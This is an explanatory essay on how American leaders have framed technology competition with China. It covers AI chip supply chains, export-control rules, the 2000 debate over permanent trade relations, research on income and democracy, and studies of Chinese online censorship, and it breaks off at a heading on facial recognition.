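# How the United States and China Have Framed Their Technology Rivalry, from Engagement to AI Dominance

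## Background on trade, chips and export controls

The United States and China compete over who makes, sells and controls advanced technology. Since about 2022, this rivalry has centred on artificial intelligence (AI) and the computer chips it runs on. The two countries also trade with each other on an enormous scale. American leaders have described this relationship in very different ways over the past fifty years, and their policies have changed along with these descriptions.

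A framing describes a situation in a way that defines what is at stake, who the parties are and what should be done. The White House's AI policy website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, opens with one: "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." The parties are nations, rather than companies or humanity as a whole. According to the page, the winner gains the power to set global standards, along with economic and security rewards. The proposed actions are to build data centres faster and to sell American chips and models to allies.

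Framings matter for policy because they lead officials to see the same event differently. Suppose a Chinese company orders ten thousand American AI chips. An official who thinks trade makes China freer will welcome the order. One who thinks the two countries are in a race will want to block it, since the chips would speed up China's progress. One who wants Chinese companies to keep needing American products will approve it, without expecting Chinese politics to change.

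President Richard Nixon's visit to Beijing in 1972 ended more than two decades of near-total separation between the United States and China. In 2000 Congress voted to grant China permanent normal trade relations (PNTR), and in December 2001 China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the rules of world trade. Engagement, the policy of drawing China into trade and international institutions to influence its behaviour, remained the official American approach until 2017, when President Donald Trump's first National Security Strategy described China as a competitor. In October 2022 President Joe Biden's administration imposed the first countrywide controls on exports of AI chips to China. In January 2025, days before leaving office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for such chips, which the second Trump administration dropped in May. Trump's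 AI Action Plan of July 2025 promoted exports of American AI technology to allied countries. In January 2026 his administration eased sales of some chips to China, and in November 2026 it restricted data centres abroad from renting chips to Chinese companies.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Federal rules written since then use "SI" instead of "AI". Researchers had long used "superintelligence" only for a system far more capable than any human, but in American official documents the term now also covers ordinary AI.

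### AI chips and who makes them

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at the same time, while a laptop's main processor handles a wide variety of instructions, a few at a time. An AI chip mostly multiplies and adds large tables of numbers, which is nearly all that a neural network needs. Most AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images for video games. The American debate is most often about the H100 and H200, both from the Californian company Nvidia.

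Developers train a large language model by feeding it enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, but in practice developers get perhaps 40% of that. To reach this threshold, a single chip would need 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or nearly 8,000 years. Doing it in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips.

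Those chips constantly exchange results as they work, so the speed of their memory and of the links between them can matter as much as their speed at arithmetic. Using a finished model to answer a question, which engineers call inference, takes far less calculation than training the model, but a popular service answers a great many questions. "Compute" means the amount of calculation available for training or running models.

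No country makes a chip like the H200 by itself. Nvidia designs it but does not own the factory that makes it. Chip designers lay out the circuits with specialised software, much of it supplied by two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) then fabricates the chip, building up the circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States also run advanced factories, but TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips.

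Fabrication depends on lithography, the use of light to print the circuit pattern onto the silicon. Light of a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, the shortest wavelength in commercial use. ASML also makes the older deep ultraviolet machines, as do Nikon and Canon in Japan. Factories can still print fine detail with the older machines by exposing each layer several times, though this is slower and usually produces more defective chips. American and Japanese companies, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, make much of the other chipmaking equipment.

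An AI chip sits next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply it with data fast enough to keep it running. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make nearly all HBM. A final step, advanced packaging, joins the processor and the memory into one unit.

China has companies at most of these steps, though they are generally some way behind the leaders. Huawei designs the Ascend series of AI chips, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is the leading Chinese chip factory, and ChangXin Memory Technologies is trying to master HBM. In 2014 the Chinese government set the goal of a world-leading industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030. American toolmakers benefited from this for some years. According to the Congressional Research Service, US exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in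 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion in 2024.

A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain that few suppliers control, so if they stop selling, everyone who depends on them has to stop too. ASML's most advanced machines are the clearest example, and some experts consider high-bandwidth memory (HBM) a chokepoint for Huawei's Ascend chips. China also controls chokepoints further up the chain, in raw materials such as gallium and germanium and in rare earth magnets.

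### How an export control works

Governments have long used trade rules to keep technology from rivals. In 1949 the United States and its West European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), whose members agreed on lists of military and industrial goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc, and soon from China. An exception for a listed item generally required every member's consent. The members dissolved COCOM in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, keeps a common list but gives no country a veto over another's sales.

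Modern US export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or know-how may go to certain countries or users. Their legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It also chairs an interagency process that includes the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). BIS deals mainly with dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Most weapons fall under separate laws, and the United States has banned arms sales to China since 1989.

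Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the buyer and how the buyer will use it.

Export controls start with the item being exported. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, which gives each type of controlled product a code and a technical description. The list describes AI chips by their performance, so a new model can fall under the rule without BIS naming it. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers involved. An H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800.

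Licence requirements also depend on where the chips are going. In July 2026 BIS (2026) gave the government of the United Arab Emirates, and companies it approved there, access to advanced computing products without a licence. Four months later, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS saw too high a risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. China is among the countries under an American arms embargo, which face the strictest treatment. Since 2023, the licence requirement for controlled chips has applied to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in one of those countries, even if it takes delivery abroad (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2023).

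A company can still export goods that require a licence if BIS approves the sale. How restrictive the requirement is depends largely on how BIS reviews applications, which it announces in advance. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it, and BIS made clear in 2023 that they can still approve sales under this policy. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on its facts without presuming an outcome.

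In January 2026, the H200 moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exports to China of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second can qualify for this review if the chips were already on sale in the United States. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. The exporter must also show that the sale will not delay American orders, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. BIS can still refuse an application that meets all these conditions. Even so, it expected about 100 more applications a year because it reasoned that companies are more likely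 to apply when denial is not presumed.

The buyer's purpose can trigger a licence requirement too. A Chinese company can train a model on chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, without any chips entering China. The rule of November 2026 addresses this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a combined TPP of more than 12 million to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. That is equivalent to about 760 H200s, far fewer than the 29,000 chips in the calculation above.

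Finally, export controls depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and people whose activities BIS considers contrary to American security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them many goods that others could buy freely. Huawei and SMIC are both on the list. According to *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, BIS added 143 names in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026.

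A list restricts only the companies it names. Huawei sold its phone brand Honor to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020; BIS did not list the new company, and Honor resumed buying American technology. Subsidiaries pose a related problem because BIS lists only some of them. In September 2025 it issued a rule that would cover any company at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended it that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension to 10 January 2027. Controls on a whole country avoid these problems but affect many more buyers. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) describes American policy as moving in that direction, from restrictions on particular firms to the October 2022 rules on the computing power behind advanced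 AI.

The most important chip factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, so American export controls would do little if they applied only within the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends them to some goods made abroad. *Out of Control*, a comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, dates the first version to 1959. The current text, BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024), covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Nearly all advanced chip factories use some American tools, so the rule can cover most of the world's best chips. In 2020 BIS extended it to any company using American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei.

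The United States has enforced its export controls on goods made abroad. BIS (2026) announced that the German engineering company Robert Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay a $36 million penalty for sending Huawei and its affiliates about $72 million worth of sensors and car software between 2020 and 2024. Bosch had made and shipped the goods outside the United States. Washington has also negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments to bring their controls on chipmaking machines closer to its own, though differences remain.

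China has responded with export controls of its own. A 2024 Chinese rule bars, in principle, dual-use exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Beijing suspended that part of the rule in November 2025, the same month Washington suspended its rule on subsidiaries. People's Daily (2026) reported in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* that China's suspension will now last until 27 January 2027.

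## The engagement argument that trade would open China

In 1979 the United States agreed to charge China the same tariffs it charged most other countries, but the president had to renew these terms every year, and Congress could object. After Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, many members of Congress wanted to make renewal depend on China's human rights record. In *Building a New Consensus on China*, a speech he gave as President Bill Clinton's national security adviser, Berger (1997) recalled that this idea won 409 votes in the House and 60 in the Senate in 1992. Clinton's administration moved away from the idea during his first two years in office.

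Permanent normal trade relations (PNTR) would end the yearly review of China's trade status. China was going to join the WTO whatever Congress decided. But WTO members owe each other permanent trade status, so if Congress refused to grant it, American companies might not get the full benefit of China's new openness that companies from other countries would.

### Clinton's argument

Clinton made the political case on 8 March 2000, and much of it concerned the size of the Chinese state. *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* (Clinton, 2000) states that only about a third of China's economy was private and that 80% of business lending went to state-owned companies. Chinese citizens had traditionally lived in government housing and used schools, clinics and shops run by their state workplaces. Clinton called this system a big source of the Communist Party's power.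 He argued that WTO entry would lower the barriers protecting state companies and that more workers would leave them for private employers, which would give the government fewer ways to control people's lives.

This part of the argument does not depend on whether Chinese people want democracy. An official who controls a worker's job, housing and medical care can punish dissent without calling the police. But a government that loses these means of control can develop others. Clinton considered this possibility mainly for the internet, where he expected censorship to fail.

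Clinton also argued that people who gain economic freedom "will demand a greater say". He gave the example of Shenyang, where many of the city's huge state factories were closing. Beijing had announced bonuses for the fiftieth anniversary of communist rule, but Shenyang could not afford to pay them, and residents protested. To ease tensions, the city allowed some voting in local elections, though the party still nominated the candidate and decided who could vote. A party official said that letting the masses have a say would improve social control. Clinton expected the official to find that freedom is hard to take back once granted. The official's explanation, which implies that the party made a small concession to avoid larger ones, seems at least as plausible.

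WTO rules would put outside pressure on the Chinese government. Clinton said an international body would, for the first time, review some of China's most important decisions and issue binding rulings on disputes. Opponents replied that China would break its promises. Clinton conceded that China was not the only country that could be accused of this, but he thought rules that 135 countries had accepted would resolve more disputes than no rules at all. This seems right for trade. The political effect is less clear, because a WTO panel can rule against a tariff or a subsidy but cannot order a government to release a prisoner. The habit of obeying outside rules would have to spread from commerce to the courts and the police, and Clinton did not explain how that would happen.

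Clinton argued that the Communist Party would sign an agreement that might weaken it because its leaders faced a dilemma. Opening the market risked unemployment, unrest and demands for freedom, but keeping it closed would drive away the investment China needed to create jobs, which could be even more destabilising. In his view, the leaders had chosen reform knowing the risks, and the United States should accept the agreement.

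Clinton said that many Chinese believed Americans did not want China to have a respected place in the world. He argued that a vote against PNTR would confirm their fears and strengthen the hardliners, whom he described as willing to use force against Taiwan and quick to jail opponents. He quoted Martin Lee, the leader of Hong Kong's Democratic Party, who feared that hope for political and legal reform would recede if the agreement failed. Clinton also had the support of Ren Wanding, a founder of the Chinese human rights movement who had been imprisoned more than once.

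Clinton said that WTO membership would not create a free society in China overnight and "doesn't guarantee that it will choose political reform". He planned to keep pressing China in other ways, including a United Nations resolution condemning its human rights record. His main claim was that membership would move China "faster and further in the right direction" than rejection would. This is very hard to refute because nobody can observe the China that would have existed without PNTR. But he also said in the speech that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand". That is a much bolder prediction, and a rich, innovative dictatorship would be evidence against it.

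### What other American leaders expected

Clinton's officials had often been cautious about predicting political reform in China. Berger admitted in 1997 that the political reforms many people had expected to follow China's economic reforms had "failed to materialize", but he still doubted that China could build a modern economy without giving its people more choices. Secretary of State Albright (1997) said in *Address by Secretary Madeleine K. Albright to the Commonwealth Club* that the administration did not base its policy on any assumptions about the future, good or bad. Two years later, Clinton (1999) said in *President Clinton's Speech on U.S. Policy toward China* that he did not assume contact between the two societies could bring about political reform by itself.

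In *A Strategy for the Future* (2000), Stanley Roth, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, explained the administration's China policy. The objective was a strong, stable, prosperous and open China, and the strategy was to integrate China into regional and global institutions. Roth used "engagement" more narrowly than most people did, to mean the tactic of constant meetings at every level, from presidents to military officers. He thought the United States could influence China's choices "only on the margins".

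When George W. Bush ran to succeed Clinton, he promised a tougher line on China, calling it "a competitor, not a strategic partner" (Dejevsky, 1999, *Bush promises tough new US line on China*). In that speech, *Distinctly American Internationalism* (Bush, 1999), he welcomed "a free and prosperous China" but warned about its missiles, navy and spying. He wanted China to be "unthreatened, but not unchecked", with strong democratic alliances around it.

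Yet Bush was more confident than Clinton's officials that trade would change politics. In June 2001, he said that people in totalitarian countries who "taste freedom in the economy" begin to ask for free speech, religious freedom and the vote (Bush, 2001, *Free Speech*). He also predicted that China's people would eventually want their liberty "pure and whole" (Bush, 2003, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

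By 2005 China had been in the WTO for almost four years, and the American trade deficit with it had reached $162 billion. In *Whither China*, a speech he gave as deputy secretary of state, Zoellick (2005) declared the policy of bringing China into the international system a success. He now wanted China to become a "responsible stakeholder", a country that helps maintain the system it benefits from. For example, it should stop tolerating the theft of intellectual property and press North Korea to give up nuclear weapons. In a later account published by the Carnegie Endowment (2019), Zoellick explained that the speech went beyond China's formal membership in the system to its conduct and respect for norms.

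Zoellick also made a stronger forecast about Chinese politics than Berger or Albright had. Closed politics "cannot be a permanent feature of Chinese society", he said, because better-off people would want more say in their future. He suggested that China extend its village elections to counties and provinces.

| Speaker | Economy | Society | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berger, 1997 | Growth depends on foreign capital, which requires more predictable commercial law | People gain more choices in their lives | Decision-making becomes less centralised |
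| Albright, 1997 | Private enterprise keeps replacing central planning | New technologies and ideas reach more people | China "might" begin to change on human rights |
| Clinton, 2000 | Markets open and the state sector shrinks | People demand a greater say | Leaders face the choice of political reform sooner |
| Bush, 2001–2003 | Economic freedom brings national wealth | People ask for free speech, religion and the vote | Leaders discover that freedom is indivisible |
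| Zoellick, 2005 | Growth continues, but so may policies that direct markets | Better-off people want more influence | Closed politics proves unsustainable |

All five expected roughly the same kind of economic liberalisation, but their forecasts about government became firmer between 1997 and 2005, even though the Communist Party kept its monopoly on power throughout.

### Commercial and security reasons for the same vote

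A member of Congress could vote for PNTR without believing that trade would change Chinese politics. Charlene Barshefsky, the US trade representative, had negotiated the agreement on China's entry into the WTO. In her West Point lecture *Trade and American National Security*, Barshefsky (2000) said that, from a pure trade perspective, it would not be wrong to end the discussion with the commercial terms.

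Those terms were favourable to American exporters. China would cut its average industrial tariff from 24.6% in 1997 to 9.4% by 2005. Its average tariff on the farm products that mattered most to the United States would fall from 31% to 14% by 2004. Foreign companies could distribute their own goods in China, and Beijing would stop requiring them to hand over technology in order to invest. For 12 years the United States could use a special safeguard against surges of Chinese imports. In return, the United States only had to make China's existing access to the American market permanent. The White House's *Permanent normal trade relations for China* put the gain in farm exports alone at $2 billion a year by 2005.

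Barshefsky called these "one-way concessions", which understates what China gained. A company deciding whether to build a factory in China would care a great deal whether Congress could raise tariffs on its products the following year, and permanent normal trade relations (PNTR) removed most of that risk.

The security argument was that trade gave China a stake in the stability of its neighbours. Barshefsky's evidence was the Asian financial crisis of 1997. South Korea and Southeast Asia then bought about a sixth of China's exports, excluding Hong Kong. China kept its currency stable and contributed to the international rescue programmes, which she attributed to self-interest. She also warned that rejecting PNTR would be dangerous in itself, because China would see no economic reason for the rejection and would become more likely to read hostile intent into everything the United States did.

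None of this requires political liberalisation, since a dictatorship also has reasons to want its customers to be able to pay. Barshefsky added that WTO entry could serve as a foundation for the rule of law in China, but her other arguments do not depend on that claim. If China grew richer, bought more American goods and kept the peace but remained a one-party state, the commercial and security cases for PNTR would hold up and the political case would fail.

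### Does growth make countries democratic?

The idea that people demand a say in government as they grow richer has a long academic history. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset (1959) proposed in *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* that industry, cities, wealth and education tend to develop together and that democracy comes with them. Social scientists call this modernisation theory. Lipset later added in *The Social Requisites of Democracy Revisited* that governments which defy supply and demand will not build genuine democracies. If so, democracy requires a market economy, but a market economy may not be enough to produce it.

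Richer countries do tend to be more democratic. *Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) compared 147 countries in the 1990s, using a political rights score from 0 to 1. On average, a country with twice the income per person of another scored about 0.13 higher.

Richer countries might be more likely to be democracies because growth turns dictatorships into democracies, or because dictatorships fall for many reasons but the new democracies last only in richer countries. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi tried to distinguish these explanations in *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), published three years before Clinton's speech, using the history of political regimes from 1950 to 1990. They found little sign that growth brings democracy about, but strong evidence that wealth helps it survive. In their data, no democracy had collapsed in a country richer than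 Argentina was in 1975, when its income per person was about $6,000 in 1985 prices. On this view, wealth would protect a Chinese democracy if one appeared, but might do little to produce one.

Acemoglu and colleagues examined another possibility, that something else causes both wealth and democracy. Countries differ in lasting ways, such as their religious history or how colonial powers once ruled them, and these differences may have made some countries both rich and democratic. Economists deal with this problem by adding country fixed effects, which give each country its own baseline. Leaving out some extra variables, the equation is:

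democracy(i, t) = α × democracy(i, t−1) + γ × income(i, t−1) + δ(i) + μ(t) + error

Here i stands for the country and t for the period. The fixed effect δ(i) accounts for everything about country i that stays the same over time, and μ(t) accounts for worldwide trends. The estimate of γ, the effect of income, then depends on whether countries become more democratic as they become richer.

Acemoglu and colleagues use the example of the United States and Colombia. The United States is richer and more democratic, which a simple comparison would count as evidence for modernisation theory. Adding fixed effects excludes this permanent gap from the comparison, so the equation tests whether Colombia becomes relatively more democratic as it becomes relatively richer. Clinton's prediction was also about change within a country, namely how China would change as its economy developed.

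The relationship between income and democracy disappears after accounting for lasting differences between countries (fixed effects). In the simplest version of the test, Acemoglu and colleagues compared changes in income and political rights in 102 countries between 1970 and 1995. A doubling of income went with a rise of about 0.02 in the political rights score, give or take 0.08. This is consistent with no effect and rules out one as large as 0.13. A comparison of 37 countries between 1900 and 2000 also showed no relationship.

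Acemoglu and colleagues then used changes in the incomes of a country's trading partners to study growth that came from outside the country. This kind of growth is fairly close to what engagement offered China, and again they found no effect on democracy. Income and democracy did rise together over the past 500 years. The researchers think this is because some societies set out long ago on paths that led to both, though they accept that income could have a causal effect over very long periods. An effect that slow would be of limited use to a president who hopes to see results within a few decades.

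In *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* (2007), Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues also disputed the claim that wealth helps democracies survive. They argued that earlier studies had left out historical factors that affect both wealth and the survival of democracy.

Other economists have challenged these results. A Kiel Institute working paper, *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)*, argues that the method was bound to produce insignificant effects, and reports a strong effect of income after a small change to the estimation. In *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures*, Cervellati, Jung and colleagues (2012) found significant effects that differ between former colonies and other countries, so an average near zero may hide real effects in both groups. Fixed effects also discard much of the variation in the data, which can make measurement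 errors more serious, as Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge.

On balance, this research gives little reason to be confident that growth would make China democratic, though it does not rule it out. It is most relevant to Zoellick's claim about better-off Chinese, and much less relevant to Clinton's argument that the party would lose power as the state sector shrank, because income per person does not measure who controls a worker's job and home.

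### The opponents of PNTR

The House approved PNTR on 24 May 2000 by 237 votes to 197. *Steelworkers Union Leader on PNTR Passage, 2000* (Becker, 2000) reports that about a third of the Democrats joined more than two thirds of the Republicans in favour. George Becker, the president of the steelworkers' union, called the vote a betrayal and predicted that hundreds of thousands of American manufacturing workers would lose their jobs. Other unions shared this fear, though *Unions oppose trade pact* (Chartier, 2000) reports that the head of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, insisted they were not against trade as such.

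The unions also attacked the political argument. In *Letter to Congress*, Sweeney (2000), then president of the AFL-CIO, directly answered Clinton's claim about binding rules. He dismissed the idea that WTO entry would bring China under the rule of law as "wishful thinking", noting that, by the US trade representative's account, China had violated all four bilateral trade agreements it had signed since 1992. He argued that WTO procedures could handle individual disputes but not "massive noncompliance", and that the organisation had no minimum labour standards to enforce.

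Critics and supporters also disagreed about whether trade or political freedom should come first. At a rally in April, the AFL-CIO demanded free speech, freedom of religion and free unions in China before any permanent trade agreement, while Clinton expected trade to help bring such freedoms about. David Bonior, a leading House Democrat, doubted that it would. In *Democrats in House Argue Against China PNTR*, USINFO's transcript of the debate, he said American workers owed their rights to the people who had struggled for them. Richard Gephardt, who led the House Democrats, had already argued in *Rep. Gephardt 5/27 Remarks to Detroit Economic Club* that the United States should use its economic power to press for change, as it had with South Africa under apartheid.

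Chinese dissidents were divided over PNTR. Unlike Lee and Ren, the former political prisoners Harry Wu and Wei Jingsheng opposed it, and the AFL-CIO included both in a collection of statements against it. Wu thought that using trade to promote democracy in a communist country was as realistic as persuading a tiger to become a vegetarian. Wei, who had spent 18 years in prison, argued that without a yearly evaluation the Chinese government would feel free to do whatever it wanted.

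For twenty years, every administration and Congress had let China's trade status continue through the yearly review, even after Tiananmen, so Beijing had good reason to doubt that Washington would ever withdraw it. Berger thought the threat of withdrawal was too blunt to be useful, because carrying it out would have destroyed the relationship it was supposed to improve. These are strong objections to using the review as a threat, but they are weaker against Wei, who also valued the yearly discussion of how China treated its people.

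Some people on each side doubted their own side's case. Wong and Bernard (2000), in *Rethinking the China Campaign*, wrote from within the labour movement that the unions' slogan, "No Blank Check for China", was misleading because PNTR gave China the same status as other trading partners. They also thought it drew attention away from corporations and American policy. *Free Trade Promotes Chinese Liberalism*, from the pro-free-trade Cato Institute, described China's entry into the WTO as a bet on a more open society and warned that the Communist Party might sacrifice large gains from trade to protect its power.

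### Mann's three scenarios

James Mann, a former Beijing correspondent for the *Los Angeles Times*, criticized the engagement argument in his 2007 book *The China Fantasy*. Mann thought Americans usually imagined only two futures for China. In the "soothing scenario", trade and prosperity lead gradually to democracy. In the "upheaval scenario", the system breaks down into chaos. Clinton's speech contained versions of both, since he hoped for a freer China and warned that a weak one could fall apart.

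Mann's third scenario was that China would keep growing, stay stable and remain a one-party state for decades. The new urban middle class might be content with this because it had done well under the party and because the much larger rural population could outvote it in a free election. Mann also thought the soothing scenario was popular partly because it let companies tell themselves that doing business in China promoted freedom there, and let politicians put off hard questions about repression.

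Supporters of permanent normal trade relations (PNTR) could accept Mann's third scenario, in which China became rich and powerful without becoming democratic, and still defend their vote. Barshefsky's commercial and security arguments would still hold, as would Clinton's claim that rejecting PNTR would have made things worse. But American leaders had justified the policy to the public partly by the hope of a freer China, and Mann complained that they had no plan for the third scenario.

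## Technology as a force for freedom or a tool of control

In his March 2000 speech, Clinton predicted that liberty would spread "by cell phone and cable modem". The number of internet addresses in China had grown from 2 million to 9 million in a year, and he expected it to pass 20 million in 2000. He expected WTO membership to help because China would abolish its tariffs on information technology by 2005. Clinton admitted that Beijing was trying to crack down on the internet. "Good luck!" he said, comparing the effort to nailing Jell-O to the wall.

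Clinton's Jell-O joke depends on the engineering claim that no government can control so much internet traffic. His premise that innovation and political empowerment go together is an economic claim. It implies that China would stop progressing even if its censorship succeeded. Either claim could be wrong without the other. If China censored the internet effectively and stagnated, Clinton would have been wrong about censorship but right about innovation. He also took the crackdown as proof of how much the internet threatened the Chinese system, but the crackdown is weak evidence of this because governments also crack down on threats they can manage.

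### Internet freedom and its critics

Hillary Clinton, as secretary of state, made internet freedom an explicit aim of American foreign policy. She gave her main speech on it in January 2010, nine days after Google announced that hackers in China had targeted the email accounts of human rights activists and that it was no longer willing to censor its Chinese search results. She compared new online barriers to the Berlin Wall and argued that countries restricting information would cut themselves off from economic progress. The State Department was already supporting tools for getting around censorship. She also warned that governments could use the same technology to crush dissent, although the speech has a reputation for naivety.

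The writer Evgeny Morozov attacked this policy in his 2011 book *The Net Delusion*. He thought American officials had drawn the wrong lesson from the Cold War, when smuggled texts and foreign radio seemed to bring down communism. In his view, authoritarian governments could learn to use the internet at least as well as their opponents. Secret police who once had to interrogate an activist to learn his friends' names could now find them on a social network. Governments could also pay bloggers to praise them. He added that most people go online for entertainment, and that having plenty of it may make them care less about politics. He also feared that Washington's embrace of American internet companies as promoters of freedom would lead other governments to treat those companies as agents of the US government.

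Morozov described what is usually called digital authoritarianism, a government's use of information technology to censor, watch and steer its population. He argued mostly from examples, but researchers have since tested several parts of his argument in China with much better data.

### What Chinese censors delete

China controls online speech largely by making companies responsible for it. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, describe three layers of control. The Great Firewall blocks entire foreign websites, such as Facebook. Keyword filters stop posts that contain banned words, but users evade them with puns such as "river crab", which in Chinese sounds like the official slogan of harmony. Human censors then read what gets through and delete what they find objectionable. A single site may employ up to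 1,000 censors, and sites that fail to comply risk a fine or closure.

The study examined the human censors. During the first half of 2011, the researchers' software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese sites before the censors reached them, then kept checking which ones had disappeared. The software collected 3,674,698 posts on 85 topics, and the researchers randomly selected 127,283 of them for further analysis. Overall, censors deleted about 13% of posts. In separate samples tracked in near real time, most deletions came within a day.

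Censors concentrated only slightly on politically sensitive topics, which suggests that silencing critics was not their main aim. They deleted 24% of posts on topics the researchers had rated as highly sensitive, compared with 16% or 17% on the rest. The researchers then identified the events behind 87 sudden bursts of discussion and compared the share of posts deleted during each burst with the share deleted on the same topic at other times. The deletion rate rose by an average of 27 percentage points when the event could bring people together outside the government's control, such as a protest or the arrest of a known organiser. It fell slightly when the event concerned government policy or other news.

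Some of the deleted posts contained no criticism. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour spread through Zhejiang province that iodised salt protected people from radiation, and shoppers rushed to buy it. Censors removed posts about the rumour at a high rate. On a local site, they also deleted every post that praised an environmental campaigner, probably because he had a record of organising people, even though the central government supported him. Censors were no more likely to delete posts attacking officials or their policies than other posts. The main exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors, which they tried to remove at all times.

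In 2011, Chinese people could insult their leaders online more freely than most outsiders assumed, which was a gain in expression. But Clinton had expected people with more freedom to demand a say in government, and the censors were removing the posts most likely to turn complaints into joint demands.

*Dilemma of Criticism*, an article on media censorship in China, contrasts this reading of the censors' motives with earlier work which found that the party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. King and his co-authors could not observe posts that filters had blocked in advance or that frightened users never wrote. Their main data also come from before Xi Jinping became party leader in late 2012 and tightened control over online speech.

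### Free internet access for Beijing students

American internet freedom programmes assumed that people behind a firewall would read uncensored news if they could reach it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested this with a field experiment among university students in Beijing. A draft of the paper gives the number of students as 1,800 (Chen and Yang, 2018), while a Stanford University summary of the published version gives roughly 1,400 (SCCEI, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*).

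The researchers randomly chose about two thirds of the students to receive 18 months of free access to a tool for bypassing the Great Firewall. During the first four months, they also encouraged some of these students to read foreign news, first with newsletters introducing foreign websites and then with news quizzes that paid small rewards. The researchers could see which foreign sites the students with the tool visited, and they repeatedly surveyed all the students about their knowledge and opinions.

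Free access alone changed very little. Nearly half of these students never used the tool, and fewer than 5% of those without encouragement used it to read foreign news. This is close to what Morozov predicted, and cost cannot explain the low use. Even outside the experiment, such tools cost at most $25 a month, yet only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly bought them.

Students who received encouragement went from spending almost no time on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* to 5.6 minutes a week, nearly half the 12.9 minutes that American subscribers spend on the newspaper's website. They kept reading after the rewards stopped, and about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access when the experiment ended. Fear of punishment seems unlikely to explain their low interest at the start, since four months of newsletters and quizzes would hardly have removed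 that fear. Chen and Yang think students had underestimated how valuable uncensored news would be to them.

The news also changed the students' views. According to SCCEI, newly exposed students were 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong, reported 21.3% less trust in the Chinese government, and were 64% more likely to plan on graduate study abroad. They were also more pessimistic about the Chinese economy. However, they were no more likely to plan to protest or otherwise confront the government. Students who lost faith in the system mostly considered leaving it, so exposure to the news does not seem to lead to political reform.

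Information spread only modestly between students. If a student who read foreign news knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang put this figure into a simple model of the whole student population. In the model, censorship remained effective when many more students received free access, but it failed to keep students uninformed when every student also received encouragement. The model assumes that the government's behaviour stays the same, but the government would probably respond if it noticed a million students reading the *New York Times*. Students in Beijing are also younger and better educated than most Chinese people, so interest in foreign news may be even lower elsewhere.

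### Facial recognition and protest in China

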